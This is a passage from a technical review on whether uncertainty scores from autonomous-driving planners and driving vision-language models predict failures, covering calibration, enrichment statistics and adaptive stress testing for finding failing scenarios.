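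*Centaur* also tests a variant, Semantic Entropy, that groups paths by their predicted scores, so that paths with similar expected outcomes count as one. Cluster Entropy identified failures slightly better than this variant or the entropy of the 100 ungrouped paths. (*Centaur* itself uses the score during driving, to make one small adjustment to the planner's weights before each decision, in the direction that should lower the entropy. A tester would have to compute the score before any such adjustment.)

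Sets of paths have since become much larger. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles to get 262,144 candidates, 32 times as many as Hydra-MDP. If each old path were replaced by 32 equally good copies, the entropy over all paths would rise by ln 32, about 3.5, in every situation. The ranking of situations would stay the same, but scores from the two planners would be impossible to compare. The ranking gets worse when some directions have more near-duplicates than others.

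### EnDfuser, for planners that sample paths

A diffusion planner starts from random noise and turns it into a path in several steps. Different noise gives a different path, so a tester can generate many paths for the same moment. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues built such a planner, EnDfuser, on the camera and laser processing of an existing system, TransFuser++ (*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They call the method "ensemble diffusion", but all the paths come from one trained network rather than from separately trained copies.

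EnDfuser draws 128 paths at a time, each with eight points covering the next two seconds. It calculates a speed for each path from two points half a second apart, and the variance of the 128 speeds is the uncertainty score. Drawing this many paths adds little computing time because a graphics processor handles them together. EnDfuser ran at 29 frames a second, compared with 33 for TransFuser++. Wintel and colleagues left direction out of the score, partly because the CARLA simulator already prescribes the route.

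The braking rule sets the car's target speed to zero if the variance exceeds a threshold. The rule was tested in closed loop on two benchmarks: LAV, which uses two towns absent from the training data, and Longest6, which uses the training towns but has denser traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

| | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeout rate |
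|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LAV, no rule** | 76.4 | 98.7% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| **LAV, threshold 0.4** | 78.1 | 98.9% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| **Longest6, no rule** | 62.6 | 91.8% | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| **Longest6, threshold 0.4** | 61.9 | 90.1% | 1.02 | 0.20 |

On Longest6 the car hit fewer vehicles but ran out of time more often, and the lower route completion outweighed the gain in safety. With a threshold of 0.3 the car braked more often, but its collision rate was 1.11, slightly worse than with no rule.

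To check whether the gain on LAV came merely from driving more slowly, Wintel and colleagues lowered the car's speed everywhere by 0.5 or 1 km/h. The larger reduction raised the driving score about as much as the rule did but caused more timeouts, which suggests that the rule brakes at better moments than a general slowdown does. But the evidence is weak. Each figure averages 27 runs whose scores had a standard deviation of about 4 or 5 points, so the gain of 1.7 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, even if all the runs were independent. Wintel and colleagues also report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of some 700,000 frames on Longest6. That would be fewer than seven frames, so either the percentage is wrong or the differences on that benchmark are largely chance.

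Their inspection of the 100 most uncertain moments in one Longest6 evaluation is more useful to a tester. Other road users were involved in 83 of them, and the remaining 17 had no visible cause. In 36, the car was making a dynamic manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or crossing a junction. Seven of the 100 involved a collision, and nine more involved other unsafe behaviour, such as cutting into traffic. Most of the 100 were therefore false leads. Without the rate for ordinary moments, these figures don't show how much more common unsafe behaviour is when the policy is uncertain.

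Variance also doesn't show how the speeds are distributed. If a share q of the paths has one speed and the rest another, and the speeds differ by d, the variance is q × (1 − q) × d². An even split reaches the threshold of 0.4 when the speeds differ by only about 1.3 metres per second. But a single path that stops while the other 127 continue at 8 metres per second also exceeds the threshold, with a variance of 0.5. Wintel and colleagues suggest entropy or the number of distinct groups of speeds as better measures.

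### Outputs trained to express uncertainty

A developer can also train a network to output its own uncertainty. The planner in Xing, Zheng and colleagues' *Mimir* (2025) predicts where the car should be in four seconds, and for each coordinate gives both a position μ and a spread b. For a true position v, training minimises:

log(2b) + |v − μ| / b

For a given error |v − μ|, this is lowest when b equals the error. The network therefore learns to output a large b in situations like those where its predictions were far off in training. That mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. If the data contain hardly any trams, training does little to match b to the real error in front of one. The same limit applies to Ryu, Yu and colleagues' *SUPER-AD* (2025), whose network outputs a spread for each patch of its map of the road, which they describe as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

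Evidential outputs are an attempt to get epistemic uncertainty from one network as well, without drawing samples. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), the network outputs four numbers for each quantity it predicts. One, γ, is the prediction. The other three (v, α and β, where v is now a new quantity) describe how uncertain both the mean and the noise around it are:

aleatoric part = β / (α − 1)

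epistemic part = β / (v × (α − 1))

The number v acts like a count of relevant observations. When v is 1, the epistemic and aleatoric parts are equal, and when v is 100, the epistemic part is a hundredth of the aleatoric part.

The weak point is how the network learns v. Training fits the network's output to the recorded values, and apart from γ, the fit depends only on α and on β × (1 + v) / v. Suppose two networks output the same γ and α = 3. One that outputs v = 1 and β = 0.4 fits every possible observation exactly as well as one that outputs v = 4 and β = 0.64. The total uncertainty is 0.4 in both, but the epistemic part is 0.2 in the first and 0.08 in the second. The recorded values can't be used to tell the two apart, so the split depends on an extra penalty that the developer adds to the training.

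*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) examines such problems across several types of prediction and concludes that the resulting epistemic uncertainty is relative rather than absolute. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this uncertainty doesn't vanish even with infinite data, although epistemic uncertainty should by definition. The paper accepts that the methods can work well in practice, but attributes this to something other than a correct measure of uncertainty. A relative score may be enough for a tester, since a search only has to rank situations, but a high value is not proof that training data were missing.

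Evidence from driving is limited. Sima and colleagues gave evidential outputs to TransFuser, a planner that predicts a single path, and adjusted its weights during driving to reduce the uncertainty. Its driving score rose from 83.4 to 84.2, compared with 85.7 when they reduced Semantic Entropy instead.

### Too little training, or several good ways to drive?

The entropy of a planner's sampled paths can be the same whether or not there is a gap in its training. Suppose the paths split evenly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Both options may be good, and the training data may hold thousands of examples of each. The paths could also split evenly between waiting and going in front of a tram, because the training data contains almost no trams.

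*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the epistemic part of the variance in robot actions as the spread between the average actions of different sets of network weights. A single trained policy has only one set of weights, so a tester can measure only the spread of actions under that set. Limited training may widen that spread, and the entropy of a single network's output can then seem to track epistemic uncertainty. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) calls this relationship indirect. Several of the methods it lists for diffusion planners and related models compare more than one network instead.

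A quick but partial check is to look at the raw scores, before they are divided by their total. Two directions that score 0.9 each have the same Cluster Entropy as two that score 0.3 each, because the division removes the difference in overall size. High raw scores suggest two good options, and low ones suggest that the planner has found none. However, the raw scores come from the same network and may be wrong where it had little training data. A simulator allows a more reliable check, because the tester can restart from the same moment, force each option in turn and see whether both end safely.

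### Driving models that also produce language

Some recent driving models generate a short explanation along with the path. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia, might generate text saying that it is changing lanes because of slower traffic ahead, and then output a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Testers can examine the text too, but so far it has been a poor indicator of uncertainty.

Such models build text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each token a probability. *UNCAP* (2025) measures the uncertainty of a written driving plan as the negative logarithm of the plan's total probability, so longer plans tend to score as more uncertain. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score 1.05, while one token with a probability of 0.5 scores only 0.69, although it is much less probable than any of the ten. *Seek Before You Move* (2026), which concerns agents that follow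 written directions, averages over the tokens before it computes a margin and an entropy.

Token probabilities have other limits. They describe the next action, not the outcome of the whole drive, as *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains. Models that produce a continuous path from noise may have no token probabilities for that path, a problem that *VLAConf* (2026) raises for robots. And when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probabilities of the answer's tokens become too high, as *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) and *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found. This is probably because once the model has written reasons for turning left, "left" becomes the obvious next word, whether or not those reasons are sound.

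Asking the model how confident it is does not solve this. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the confidence vision-language models state is largely unconnected to their preceding reasoning. Sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ can also fail. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows that the answers may agree even when the image is ambiguous, and that small changes to the image reveal more of the disagreement.

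Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, on questions about driving. Their uncertainty score combines entropy with a measure of how far the answer depends on the relevant parts of the image. They calculated how often a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one, which would be 50% by chance. The results ranged from 49% to 57% on questions from French driving theory tests, and from 52% to 67% on questions about objects around the car. Alpamayo 1.5 ranked first of the five on the theory questions but last on the object questions. When they added glare to the images for the object questions, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 42% to 30%, but its average confidence apparently stayed above 90%. These tests concern answers to questions, so they do not show how well the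 score would work for the paths that a model drives.

It is also unclear how closely the text is related to the path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene, and the models produced nearly identical paths. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a case where an altered image changed Alpamayo 1.5's explanation from moving right to moving left, but its path stayed about the same. Another benchmark, VLADriveBench, found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does influence its actions. Until this is settled, a tester can't assume that uncertainty expressed in the text reflects uncertainty about the path.

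A mismatch between explanation and path may be a more useful sign. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, mostly for describing something the images did not support. In 26 of the other 100 pairs, the path did not match the explanation. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. These rates rest on only nine unsafe paths, so they are rough, and a tester who checked only mismatches would have missed two of the nine.

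## How well does high uncertainty predict failure?

Failures are usually more common where a policy's uncertainty score is high, but how much more common varies widely. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, by Marvi and colleagues, the 10% of simulated trips with the highest scores failed at roughly four to six times the average rate. But with one of the scores Sima and colleagues tried, flagged cases failed less often than average. The result depends on the policy, the score, which failures the researchers counted, and what they compared them with.

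### Recall, precision and enrichment

Suppose a policy fails in 1 of every 10,000 cases, and a tester flags every case whose uncertainty score is above a threshold. The threshold catches 90% of the failures but also flags 5% of the safe cases, which are false alarms. A million cases would divide like this:

| | Failure | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 949,905 | 949,915 |

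Recall is the share of failures that the tester flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that fail, here 90 of 50,085, or about 0.18%. Enrichment compares that precision with the failure rate among all cases:

enrichment = precision / overall failure rate = recall / share of cases flagged

Both forms give about 18. This score is quite good for a search, because a tester who runs only flagged cases finds a failure every 556 runs on average, instead of every 10,000. It is far too low for an alarm in a moving car, which would give more than 550 false alarms for every failure it caught.

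The saving depends on how much less compute it takes to score a case than to run it. For each failure found, the tester has to score about 11,100 cases and run 556 of them. If scoring a case takes 1% of the compute of running it, the total is equivalent to about 667 runs, still a fifteenth of what random testing needs. But if computing the score requires simulating the whole drive, the tester saves nothing, because the simulation already shows how the drive ends.

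Enrichment also has a maximum of 1 divided by the overall failure rate, reached when every flagged case fails. That maximum is 10,000 in this example but only 5 for a policy that fails in a fifth of its cases, so it is risky to compare enrichment between very good and very bad policies.

### From a ranking to a probability

Marvi and colleagues sorted 113,000 trips by the policy's uncertainty and found that the failure rate rose with each tenth, from 1.01% in the lowest to 14.96% in the highest. The trips took place in 10,000 recorded road scenes on which the policy had not trained. In training, it had shared the road with simulated cars rewarded for raising its uncertainty. Collisions were the most common failure, and the share of trips that never finished grew fastest in relative terms.

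The top tenth's failure rate, 14.96%, is 14.8 times the bottom group's. A tester who didn't use uncertainty would pick trips at random, so the overall failure rate is a better baseline. The paper gives that rate only by type: 2.25% of cars collided, 1.13% left the road and 0.20% did not finish. If no trip failed in two ways, the overall rate is the sum, 3.58%. The top tenth then holds 0.1 × 14.96 / 3.58, or about 42%, of all failures, and its enrichment is 4.2 (its failure rate divided by the overall rate).

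Some trips probably failed in two ways, for instance by leaving the road and then hitting something. If so, fewer trips failed overall, and the top tenth holds a larger share of them. But trips in each of the other nine groups failed at least 1.01% of the time, so the overall rate is at least (14.96 + 9 × 1.01) / 10, or 2.41%. The top tenth's share is therefore at most 62%, and its enrichment is at most 6.2.

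These figures are rough, partly because the published rates are not quite consistent. Although 99.72% of cars reached their goal, 2.25% collided and only 0.29% did both, so the rates may have been counted in different ways. The trips are also not independent, because about eleven cars shared each scene, all driven by the same policy, and a crash between two of them presumably counts as two failed trips.

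For a policy that fails less often, the same uncertainty score would have lower precision but similar enrichment. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), another policy collided in 0.44% of unseen scenarios from the same dataset and left the road in 0.31%. If a tester could flag that policy's failures with the same 42% recall and false alarm rate of about 9%, precision would fall from 15% to about 3.5% because there are fewer failures to find. Enrichment would be about 4.6, much as before.

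Neither measure gives the probability that a particular trip will fail. An uncertainty score of 1.3 is not a probability, so Marvi and colleagues converted their scores with a logistic curve:

probability of failure = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × U))

Here U is the score, and a and b are two numbers fitted on 1,000 scenes from the training set. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed failure rates. The expected calibration error measures this by grouping trips by predicted probability and averaging the gaps between the predicted and observed rates, with more weight on larger groups. On the unseen scenes, it was 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

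A small error is easy to achieve when failures are rare, so the curve's 1.4-point error is less impressive than it sounds. A formula that gave every trip the overall failure rate would have an error near zero but would be useless for choosing tests. An error of 1.4 points is also larger than the failure rate in the lowest group. The curve can probably be used to separate risky trips from ordinary ones, but it is a poor basis for stating how rarely the policy fails when its score is low.

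### Before the failure, or because of it?

An uncertainty score helps a search for failures only if it is high before the failure happens. Marvi and colleagues do not specify which moment of a trip a score comes from, or whether it is an average over the whole trip. Some cars both collided and reached their goal, so at least some trips continued after the crash. A car wedged against another one is in a position that may have been rare in training, so the crash could have caused part of its high score.

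Averaging the uncertainty score over a trip may hide a short warning of failure. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports that entropy may rise only briefly near a robot arm's failure.

*Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow written directions, shows how much the results depend on which decisions are counted. It measures prediction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case. Chance gives 0.5, and a lower value means that failures tend to have lower scores than safe cases. Signals taken from the agents' own outputs had AUROCs between 0.301 and 0.673 for predicting collisions. But a blocked agent often tried the same forward step again, so one obstacle could produce a long series of collisions. Counting only decisions at positions with no earlier block narrowed the range to between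 0.478 and 0.645, or from close to chance to modestly better than chance.

Grewal and colleagues handled timing more carefully in their 2024 experiment with the DAVE-2 steering network. They collected 265 failures in which the simulated car left the track, discarded every frame after the car had left it, and looked at the one, two or three seconds before. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Compute the scores during normal driving in sunny weather and fit a statistical distribution to them.
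2. Set a threshold that normal driving should rarely exceed.
3. Count a failure as predicted if the highest score in the window before it exceeds the threshold.

They compared ensembles and dropout with two existing monitors. SelfOracle measures how badly a separate network reconstructs the camera image, which indicates how unfamiliar the image is. ThirdEye uses maps of which parts of the image influence the steering. These are the averages over all the failures' conditions, in per cent:

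| Method | Recall, 1 s before | Recall, 2 s | Recall, 3 s | Precision, 1 s | Precision, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ensemble of 50** | 100 | 99 | 84 | 100 | 89 |
| **Ensemble of 5** | 100 | 97 | 84 | 81 | 71 |
| **Dropout, 32 runs** | 98 | 95 | 83 | 39 | 34 |
| **SelfOracle** | 94 | 79 | 64 | 67 | 53 |
| **ThirdEye** | 93 | 89 | 82 | 25 | 24 |

Ensembles did best, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Dropout caught nearly as many failures. Some of the gap in precision comes from the thresholds, though, because Grewal and colleagues reported each method at the threshold where it performed best on these same failures. At those thresholds, the expected false alarm rate in normal driving was 0.1% for the ensembles, 1% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 5% for ThirdEye. Precision also depends on how many normal windows the experiment included, so it would be far lower for a policy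 that rarely fails.

Every method has lower recall three seconds before a failure than two seconds before. At the test speed of 30 miles an hour, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds, which earlier research with the same simulator found was enough warning to avoid a failure. A tester who is looking for failures doesn't need that warning, but should still prefer the earlier scores. One second before it leaves the track, the car may already be drifting over the edge line, where a network trained on good driving has little experience. A high score at that point may show only that the car has already started to go off course.

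### Did the score detect failure or weather?

Some of the failures in that experiment happened in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and others in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest happened in sunshine and involved "mutants", networks with faults deliberately introduced into their training. All the networks that produced the scores were trained only on sunny images.

Grewal and colleagues say they counted false alarms on sunny laps driven by a fault-free network, although elsewhere they write that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If the failures come from snow and the safe driving comes from sunshine, a detector that only recognised snow would catch every failure with no false alarms. Ruling this out would require the uncertainty scores from stretches where the car drove safely through snow.

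There are signs that the uncertainty scores were partly responding to the weather itself. In extreme conditions, the ensemble of five had 100% recall at one, two and three seconds before a failure. If the score were responding to the approaching failure, recall should drop further ahead of it, as it did in milder weather, to 70% at three seconds. SelfOracle, which has no access to the steering network, also did well in extreme conditions, with an average precision of 72% and a recall of 95%, compared with 42% and 100% for the ensemble of five.

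The results for the mutants, which weather cannot explain, are the best evidence in the experiment that disagreement between networks helps predict failure. On the mutants, SelfOracle's recall fell from 82% at one second to 41% at three seconds, while the recall of the ensemble of five fell from 100% to 81%, with no false alarms.

Even so, the result may not be evidence about the uncertainty of the policy that failed. The scores apparently came from newly trained, sound networks that processed images recorded during a faulty network's drive. The sound networks disagree because the faulty one steers the car to parts of the road where they seldom drive. That disagreement is useful for monitoring, but a tester who computes a faulty policy's own score might find that all its copies agree fully on the same mistake.

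### The same kind of score on different policies

Sima and colleagues tested several scores on 12,146 moments from real drives. For each moment, the planner proposed a path for the next four seconds and the NAVSIM benchmark rated it:

rating = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on drivable area) × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

In the study, a failure is a rating of zero. In practice, this means a collision or leaving the drivable area, since either one sets the rating to zero regardless of everything else. By this definition, 15.6% of moments were failures for the planner Hydra-MDP and 24.1% for TransFuser.

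They published recall and accuracy, the share of all moments that the threshold sorted correctly. Accuracy is misleading when failures are the minority. Cluster Entropy was the best score for Hydra-MDP, with an accuracy of 73.6%, but flagging nothing at all would have been 84.4% accurate. Precision is more useful and follows from the published numbers. With a recall of 62.8%, caught failures are 9.8% of all moments. The rest of the accuracy, 63.8%, must be safe moments that the score left alone. That leaves 20.6% that were safe but flagged, so precision is 9.8 / (9.8 + 20.6), or 32%, and enrichment is 2.1. The same calculation gives the other rows:

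| Planner and score | Threshold | Recall | Accuracy | Precision | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydra-MDP, Cluster Entropy** | 0.8 | 62.8% | 73.6% | 32% | 2.1 |
| **Hydra-MDP, entropy of 100 ungrouped paths** | 0.8 | 61.7% | 70.4% | 29% | 1.9 |
| **Hydra-MDP, disagreement between ratings** | 1500 | 41.3% | 68.3% | 22% | 1.4 |
| **Hydra-MDP, Semantic Entropy** | 0.2 | 75.2% | 61.9% | 26% | 1.6 |
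| **Hydra-MDP, Semantic Entropy** | 0.8 | 62.5% | 72.2% | 31% | 2.0 |
| **Hydra-MDP, Semantic Entropy** | 1.1 | 41.7% | 73.2% | 27% | 1.7 |
| **Hydra-MDP, Semantic Entropy** | 1.4 | 10.9% | 82.5% | 32% | 2.1 |
| **TransFuser, Semantic Entropy** | 0.8 | 35.3% | 63.1% | 29% | 1.2 |
| **TransFuser, evidential outputs** | 0.1 | 47.2% | 34.9% | 18% | 0.7 |
| **TransFuser, evidential outputs** | 0.9 | 7.4% | 71.2% | 22% | 0.9 |

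The "disagreement between ratings" compares Hydra-MDP's separate predictions for outcomes such as collisions and progress. Sima and colleagues tried it because those predictions had looked inconsistent with one another in failures they inspected.

At best, selecting cases by uncertainty doubled the rate at which a tester would find failures compared with random selection. Selecting by evidential outputs did worse than random. Raising the Semantic Entropy threshold from 0.2 to 1.4 excluded most of the failures but barely increased the failure rate among the remaining cases, so starting with the highest scores would find failures little faster than testing any case with a moderately high score. In the self-play simulation, by contrast, failures were clearly concentrated among the trips with the highest uncertainty.

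All the enrichment figures in the table describe whatever the labels covered, which may not be only ratings of zero. Given the average ratings, at most 3.8% of moments can have a rating of zero for Hydra-MDP, and at most 11% for TransFuser. The labels must therefore have included other failures, or the test must have used a different selection of moments.

Results for other methods also change with the policy. The forecaster in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* raised the failure rate by 187% over random choice for one driving system, InterFuser, but by only 37% for another, TransFuser.

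### When a high score changes the driving

Sima and colleagues also used the uncertainty scores to trigger a fallback rule. Whenever the score exceeded the threshold, the rule replaced Hydra-MDP's planned path with the nearest of 20 paths that had done well on average. With Cluster Entropy as the trigger, the share of paths without an at-fault collision rose from 98.4% to 99.7%, and the share that stayed on the drivable area rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. But the car was safer mostly because it hardly moved, and its progress rating fell from 86.5 to 8.2. The overall rating fell from 90.3 to 64.2.

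The other scores led to similar outcomes. Cluster Entropy had caught the most failures, but it also triggered the fallback most often, so it produced slightly worse driving than Semantic Entropy. The braking rule of Wintel and colleagues, by contrast, left driving performance nearly unchanged but prevented few collisions.

Such a large drop in progress is hard to reconcile with the earlier table. If the rule had replaced only the 30% of paths that Cluster Entropy flagged there, progress could not have fallen below about 56, even if every replacement path had kept the car still. The rule apparently intervened far more often than that. Either way, the car lost most of its progress to the interventions, while an offline search with a precision of 32% would need only about three runs to find each failure.

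### Which kind of uncertainty predicts mistakes?

*Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that epistemic uncertainty is the better guide to failure for only some kinds of mistake, even though it indicates missing training. The paper studied networks that predict what other road users will do, which are one part of a driving system and not a complete policy. An ensemble of five networks predicted whether each road user would go straight, turn left, turn right or stop, and a wrong prediction counted as a failure. The networks were trained at a single junction in China and tested at that junction and two that were new to them.

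| | Training junction | New junction, Bulgaria | New junction, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC, entropy of the average** | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.792 |
| **AUROC, mutual information** | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.752 |
| **Mean entropy of the average** | 0.318 | 0.299 | 0.429 |
| **Mean mutual information** | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.148 |

Mutual information, the epistemic part of the uncertainty, rose at both new junctions, as it should, whereas total entropy was slightly lower in Bulgaria than at home. Within each junction, however, total entropy was better at picking out the wrong answers. This makes sense if many of the mistakes came from road users whose intentions were unclear, because total entropy includes that aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information leaves it out. Testers may therefore find more failures with total entropy, though they have reason to look at mutual information if they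 want failures that more data would fix.

When the task was to predict exact paths, the order reversed. Shao and colleagues gradually removed the most uncertain predictions and measured how fast the average error of the rest fell. On a scale where 0 is random removal and 1 is removal of the largest errors first, disagreement between the networks scored 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 for the spread between possible manoeuvres.

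They then ran the same kind of test on two published path predictors with data from real city driving. Uncertainty worked well for Trajectron++, at 0.73, and poorly for PGP, at 0.24. Using five networks instead of one raised these scores only to 0.78 and 0.27. PGP was among the most accurate predictors of its time, but it draws its paths from a fixed distribution of random noise and then merges them into clusters. Shao and colleagues suspect that these steps distort the spread of the paths. They concluded that uncertainty is promising for detecting failures but should be used cautiously, with a design suited to each predictor. The lower AUROC at the American junction also supports Guan and colleagues' warning that uncertainty estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

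### What the tester counts as a failure

Shao and colleagues count wrong predictions as failures, but a wrong prediction about a cyclist may never affect the car's own driving, let alone cause a collision. NAVSIM comes closer to measuring collisions because it simulates four seconds of the planned path, but it is an open-loop test, which Sima and colleagues list as a limitation. It counts a risky path as a failure even if the planner would have corrected it half a second later, and it counts a small error as safe even if the error would have grown into a crash.

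Open-loop and closed-loop results can even conflict. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the plans of a driving model called VaVAM were closer to the human driver's path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in drives it completed (2.0 metres). Adjusting the plans by a few centimetres raised the model's closed-loop score by 16.5 points. If a tester defined failure as distance from the human path, an uncertainty score could predict that failure very well and still be lower in the drives that end in a collision.

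Other failures come from the test itself. When Marvi and colleagues moved their policy to the nuPlan dataset, its collision rate was 9.53%, because the other cars replayed recorded drives and did not react to it. On another dataset, Argoverse 2, the policy left the road in 26.67% of trips, compared with 1.15% on nuPlan. Most of that difference arises because the road boundary on the Argoverse 2 map cuts diagonally across open junctions, so legal turns count as leaving the road. Nobody measured recall on Argoverse 2, but it would have looked poor, because these turns count as failures and a policy has no reason to be uncertain about them.

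## How does a search use uncertainty to find failing scenarios?

In the simplest search, a tester collects scenarios, computes an uncertainty score for each, and tests those with the highest scores. Other searches create new scenarios and use uncertainty to decide what to change. The published experiments give limited evidence about how much using uncertainty helps, because most combine it with other signals or measure something other than the number of failures found.

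### Ranking a pool of scenarios

The pool can hold recorded drives. The policy processes each recorded moment without controlling the car. The tester then rebuilds the highest-scoring scenes in a simulator and runs them in closed loop. Like any open-loop test, this scoring covers only positions that the human driver reached.

The pool can also include simulated scenarios if scoring one takes less computation than running it to the end. For example, the tester might simulate the first three seconds of every scenario and finish only those where the policy is most uncertain, or score scenarios in a simple simulator and test the high-scoring ones in a detailed one. The tester can also modify high-scoring runs that ended safely. If the policy was unsure about a left turn but got across, the tester can start the oncoming car half a second earlier and run the scenario again.

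If 500 scenarios in the pool are variations on one left turn, they may fill the top of the list, and the tester will find the same failure again and again. The tester can avoid this by taking only a few scenarios from each group of similar ones.

### One score for a whole scenario

The policy makes several decisions a second, so the tester needs a rule for turning many scores into one. Here are three made-up scenarios with ten decisions each:

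| | Scores | Maximum | Mean | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fog throughout** | 0.5 at every decision | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Pedestrian steps out on a clear day** | 0.05, with one decision at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.115 | 0.65 |
| **Pedestrian steps out in the rain** | 0.3, with one decision at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Each rule favours different scenarios. The mean favours conditions that keep uncertainty high throughout a scenario, such as fog or an unfamiliar town. The maximum favours the single most uncertain decision, which suits failures that follow from one mistake. The largest rise favours sudden events, because it ignores the starting level of uncertainty. That helps to separate a hazard from bad weather, but a scenario where uncertainty is constantly high scores zero.

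The maximum also depends on scenario length. If each decision's score independently has a 1% chance of exceeding some threshold because of random noise, a scenario with 20 decisions has an 18% chance of at least one such score, and a scenario with 200 decisions has an 87% chance. Long scenarios will fill the top of the list unless the tester compares scenarios of equal length or uses a steadier measure, such as the average of the highest tenth of scores. Noise affects the largest rise even more, because subtracting one score from another doubles the noise variance if the noise in the two is independent.

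### Adaptive stress testing

A ranking can find only the failures that are already in the pool. Adaptive stress testing creates new ones by giving a search program control over the tested car's surroundings. Researchers first used the method on a collision avoidance system for aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car followed fixed driving rules rather than a learned policy, but the method works the same way for both.

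The simulator contains the tested car, the road and the pedestrians. At each step, the search program chooses the environment actions, which in this experiment were six numbers for each pedestrian. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration, and four added errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The simulator carries out these actions, the car responds, and the simulator reports whether the run has reached a failure state, which here is any collision with a pedestrian. Because the search program chooses everything that would otherwise be random, repeating the same actions reproduces the same collision.

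After each step, the search program receives a reward R:

- for a collision, R = 0
- if time runs out without a collision, R = −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance from the car to the nearest pedestrian)
- for any other step, R = −log(1 + M)

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the chosen actions are from the expected ones, in units of their usual variation. A run that ends 3 metres from the pedestrian receives −13,000 and one that ends 1 metre away receives −11,000, so the program can make progress before it causes a collision. The small penalties at the other steps favour collisions that need little unusual behaviour.

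The search aims to find the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a journal article on the method, explains that some failures are inevitable in complex traffic, so testers need to know which ones are most likely. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure as a separate task from finding any failure and from estimating how often failures happen.

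Koren and colleagues' step penalty only roughly approximates likelihood. In a normal distribution, the logarithm of the probability density falls by M²/2 from its peak. Ten steps with M = 1 reduce it by 5 in total, and one step with M = 10 reduces it by 50, so the ten mild steps are far more likely. But the reward penalizes the ten mild steps more, by 6.9 in total compared with 2.4 for the extreme step. A search that uses this formula may therefore return a collision caused by one violent movement when a more likely collision exists.

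Koren and colleagues compared two search programs. One was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends more of its runs on branches that have brought high rewards. The other used deep reinforcement learning to train a network that chooses the actions. When a single pedestrian started 2 metres from the centre of the lane, tree search took about 491 million simulator steps, and its best collision had a total reward of −131. The network took 800,000 steps and reached −62, which means a more likely collision. When the pedestrian started 4 metres away and only had to keep walking to be in the car's path, the gap narrowed to 1.85 million steps against 800,000. (The tree-search figures are averages for one run multiplied by 100, to allow for the many runs needed to trust the result.)

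The basic method often finds collisions that the car could not have avoided, and tends to return the same failure repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran it on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. In all 25 failures it returned, the cause was a pedestrian moving too close to a car. They then changed the reward for a failure from zero to an amount that grew with the average distance between its path and the paths of failures already found. With the same number of iterations, the search returned 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which the front car braked too little for a pedestrian, and 6 in which the rear car came too close to the car ahead.

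In these experiments, every run of a search also began from the same scene. *Dynasto* (2026) removes that restriction by using reinforcement learning to control how other road users behave and an evolutionary search to vary the starting conditions.

### Putting action values into the reward

These rewards don't depend on how uncertain the tested policy is. But adaptive stress testing allows an optional extra reward term at every step, and a tester could use an uncertainty score there. The search would then need access to the policy's outputs, which the basic method doesn't require.

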